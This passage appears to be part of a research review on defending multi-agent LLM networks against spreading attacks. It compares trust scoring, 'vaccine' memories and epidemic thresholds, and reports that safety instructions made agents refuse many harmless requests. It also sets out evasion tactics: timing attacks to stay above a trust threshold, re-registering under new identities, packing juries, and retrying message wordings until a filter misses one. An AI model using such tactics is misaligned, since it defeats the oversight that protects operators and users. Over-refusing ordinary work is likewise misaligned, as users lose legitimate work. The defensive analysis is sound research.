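*DynaTrust* gives each agent a score that falls quickly after unsafe behaviour and recovers slowly. A small model checks every instruction. If it flags a risk or has low confidence, a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on the instruction. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system removes the agent and creates a replacement with the same role but a clean memory.

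Across four agent frameworks and five models, Li and colleagues' defence blocked 92.4% of attacks and flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. It reduced the share of tasks completed from 85.4% to 84.9%. They don't state how many agents took part. In their longest example, with 20 attacks over 100 turns, the sleeper agent's score first dropped at turn 7, but the system didn't remove the agent until turn 69.

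An attacker who understands the score might avoid removal altogether. In simplified form, an agent that starts with full trust has the score

T = (1 + g) / (1 + g + Ψb)

after g safe and b unsafe interactions, where Ψ is the extra weight of unsafe ones. If Ψ is 10, an attacker that behaves well five times before each attack never falls below 0.33, so it can continue indefinitely. A higher Ψ would catch this attacker but would also punish honest agents more for false alarms.

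Network size matters most if each agent keeps its own record of the others. Two agents in a large group rarely meet twice, so an attacker can deceive each of the others once without meeting an agent that has already had a bad experience with it. A shared record solves this problem only while the attacker keeps the same identity. An agent that registers again starts with a score of 0.5 under Ebrahimi and colleagues' system and 1.0 under *DynaTrust*.

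Starting newcomers at a low trust score would make it less useful for attackers to rejoin under new identities, but it would also shut out honest newcomers. If 6% of agents leave each round and earning trust takes 20 rounds, only 29% of honest newcomers stay long enough to earn it. Making registration expensive, or linking each agent to a verified owner, may therefore matter more than the scoring formula.

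Attackers can also use new identities to fill a jury. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes mostly honest jurors. Suppose the system picks five jurors at random from the ten agents with the relevant expertise, and six of those ten are malicious. Attackers then hold a majority of the jury 74% of the time, even if those six are only 1% of a network of 600 agents.

### Agents instructed to resist

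A designer can prepare each agent to refuse malicious instructions instead of relying on a central detector. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They gave one agent a malicious instruction intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Some agents had safety instructions, and others had a "vaccine", a planted memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses or stays alert, and an active version, in which it also warns other agents.

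The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence and model. In a separate test, they asked single agents to carry out unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

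The standard errors for the first column are two to three points, so the active vaccine's lead over the instructions may be chance. The difference in cooperation is much clearer, and it would grow with the number of handovers. If a task requires five agents in a row to accept an unusual request, and each decides independently, the task succeeds about 50% of the time without a defence, 52% with active vaccines and 4% with passive instructions. A small test with one handover could make the loss of cooperation under the instructions look acceptable.

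The effects of the vaccine instructions also differed between models, which the averages don't show. For GPT-3.5, the share of runs without an explosion fell from 86% to 72% with one instruction and to 67% with the other. For GPT-4o mini, the passive instruction had no effect, while the active one raised the share from 50% to 86%.

If ten such teams work independently, the chance that none causes an explosion is 35% with active vaccines and 7% without a defence.

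The vaccine may also stop working sooner in a large network. It is the agent's first memory, so a system that drops the oldest text first will lose it when the context window fills. With 200-token messages and a 200,000-token window, the window fills after 200 rounds for an agent that reads five neighbours, but in the second round for one that reads 599. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) includes this kind of forgetting in its epidemic model as a loss of immunity.

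### How many agents need protection

An operator may be able to protect only some of the agents, because others belong to different companies. If each infected agent infects R others on average and a share p of the network is fully protected, each infected agent infects only R(1 − p) others. The spread dies out if this number is below 1, so the required share is

p > 1 − 1/R

If each infected agent would infect three others on average without a defence (R = 3), stopping the spread requires fully protecting two thirds of agents, or 400 of 600. A defence that blocks only 70% of infections has to cover 95% of agents when R = 3, and when R = 4 it can't stop the spread even if it covers all of them.

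Protecting fewer agents than the threshold requires still helps. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (2026) argues that the threshold alone is a poor way to compare protection schemes, because they can have very different effects below it. In the random-pair model with R = 3 and agents that can become infected again, protecting 40% of agents cuts the long-run infected share from 67% to 27%. Among the unprotected agents, the share falls to 44%.

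The formula assumes that all agents have similar numbers of contacts. Hubs change the result because they are both more likely to receive harmful content and able to pass it to more agents. In a randomly linked network where k is an agent's number of links and τ is the chance that content crosses a link,

R = τ × (average of k² − average of k) / (average of k)

Suppose 570 agents have four links each, 30 hubs have 50 each, and τ is 0.14. The formula gives an R of 3.0, whereas a calculation that uses only the average of 6.3 links per agent gives about 0.7 and predicts that the content dies out. A defence that protects agents at random would again need to cover about 400 of them, but protecting only the 30 hubs lowers R to about 0.25.

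*EpidemIQs* (2025), in which language-model agents run and analyse epidemic simulations, found a similar difference for a disease with R = 4. Stopping it required vaccinating 75% of people at random, or about 10% if the best-connected people were vaccinated first. At 7% coverage, the disease still reached 29% of the population, a figure the analysing agent misread as 4%.

In a changing network, the operator has to find the hubs while the system runs, and new hubs may appear after the protection is in place. Clusters can also cause problems, because protection can remain concentrated in parts of a network and leave remote groups exposed (*What is emergence, after all?*, 2025).

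### Limits on links

Limiting how many links an agent can have prevents large hubs from forming and makes other defences easier to extrapolate. For example, if content spreads after a single exposure with an infection-to-recovery ratio β/γ of 0.5, the eigenvalue threshold implies that a filter has to block 60% of harmful messages to stop it in a complete graph of six agents, and 99.7% in one of 600. If every agent has four links, blocking 50% is enough whatever the network's size.

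Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that separating agents' memories and privileges, and monitoring according to topology, may last longer than filtering prompts alone. They base this on a survey of attacks and defences, not on tests with networks of several sizes.

Fewer links can slow normal coordination. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues with 10,000 agents, populations of QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree on a word with four links per agent as when anyone could meet anyone. With 16 links they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the delay nearly disappeared. A moderate limit may therefore avoid most of the delay. But sparse networks were usually easier for committed attackers to tip, so a limit that keeps a hostile instruction from spreading can make a shared convention less secure.

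Ebrahimi and colleagues found that accuracy in a network of five agents stopped improving at six of the ten possible links and fell beyond seven. They suspect the agents had too much to read. If so, a limit on links would have helped normal work as well.

### Repair that spreads between agents

A large network can be safer than a small one if a defence spreads through it as easily as an attack. *Cowpox* uses this idea against the altered picture from *Agent Smith*, which agents store in their albums and pass on. A few protected agents check their own answers for harmful content. When one finds some, it replaces the picture that caused it with a "cure", a harmless picture altered so that agents select it over the malicious one. The cure then spreads to unprotected agents through ordinary conversations.

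In a network of 128 agents, adding four protected agents cut the share infected in round 50 from between 94% and 99%, depending on the attack, to at most 3%. Four is far fewer than the coverage formula would require, because the formula assumes that protection doesn't spread. According to *Cowpox*, the network recovers if a cured agent converts infected agents more readily than infected agents convert cured ones. That condition doesn't depend on the number of agents.

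Most agents still became infected before they recovered. Between 84% and 92% had been infected at least once by round 32, and at the peak 55% to 78% were infected at the same time. Later recovery may be good enough when an infected agent writes a harmful sentence in a conversation, but not when it leaks a password.

The researchers also increased the network to 512 agents while keeping four protected ones, which reduced the protected share from 3% to 0.8%. The infection peak came later and was higher, and a smaller share of agents escaped infection. We would expect this if the cure starts with one agent and has to catch up with the infection. When agents are paired at random, the number with the cure can grow by at most 50% per round, so reaching half the network takes at least 10 rounds with 128 agents, 14 with 600 and 32 with a million. Keeping the share of protected agents constant should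 prevent most of this extra delay.

*Cowpox* also largely avoids the false-alarm problem, even though its checker isn't very accurate. With a single check, 2.8% of all test items were false alarms and 12.5% were misses. With three checks, the figures were 7.9% and 3.0%. The number of false alarms doesn't grow with the network, because four protected agents together produce only about two answers per round. Each false alarm only replaces one harmless picture with another. When there was no attack, the defence had almost no effect on the quality of agents' answers. After an attack, it couldn't fully restore lost information, and the agents' conversations could become repetitive because the same few cures kept circulating.

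Mixing different kinds of agents also helped. When agents used one of two vision-language models and one of two systems for selecting pictures, the malicious picture spread less well, while the cure worked almost as well as before. The cure only has to influence which pictures agents select, but the attack also has to make the model produce a particular sentence.

Other evidence also suggests that interaction can improve safety. In the software teams that McAllister and colleagues studied, a reviewer and a fixer undid nearly all of the sabotage. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests, majority voting outperformed credibility scores on mathematical word problems, even when three of the five agents were hostile. Hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer, and the researchers think the honest agents may have persuaded them. Agents on Microsoft's platform also picked up cautious habits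 from each other's posts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, protocols and roles.

Of these examples, only *Cowpox* tested a spreading repair in networks of several sizes, using one kind of simulated conversation. A channel that spreads repairs can also spread attacks. *Agent-Native Immune System* warns that malicious agents could distribute harmful "vaccines", and *Cowpox* relies on agents accepting an altered picture from an unfamiliar agent, just as the original attack does.

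### Attackers who adapt

A defence can pass every size test and still fail once attackers learn how it works. Few of the studies checked for this.

| Study | Largest network | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | No |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 5 | No, the hostile agents followed fixed instructions |
| Li and colleagues | Not stated | Only in part: it hid attacks among harmless actions but didn't react to its score |
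| Peigné and colleagues | 7 | No, the researchers used 12 fixed prompts |
| *Cowpox* | 512 | Yes, once, with 128 agents |

In the *Cowpox* test, the attacker obtained a cure and altered it to make a new malicious picture that agents would prefer to the cure. The attacker released this picture in round 65, after the first outbreak. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first, apparently because the cure was already hard to outcompete. The researchers argue that a cure exists for any malicious picture, since a cure has fewer requirements to meet. Even if they are right, it is unclear how often the protected agents would have to produce a new cure, because the test covered only one such response by the attacker.

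Larger networks also give attackers more chances to learn. If an attacker words each message differently, a filter that misses 1% of malicious messages will almost certainly let at least one through to 599 recipients. An attacker who can see which message worked can then send that wording to everyone. A test at several sizes should therefore let the attacker see the results and retry as many times as the larger network would allow.
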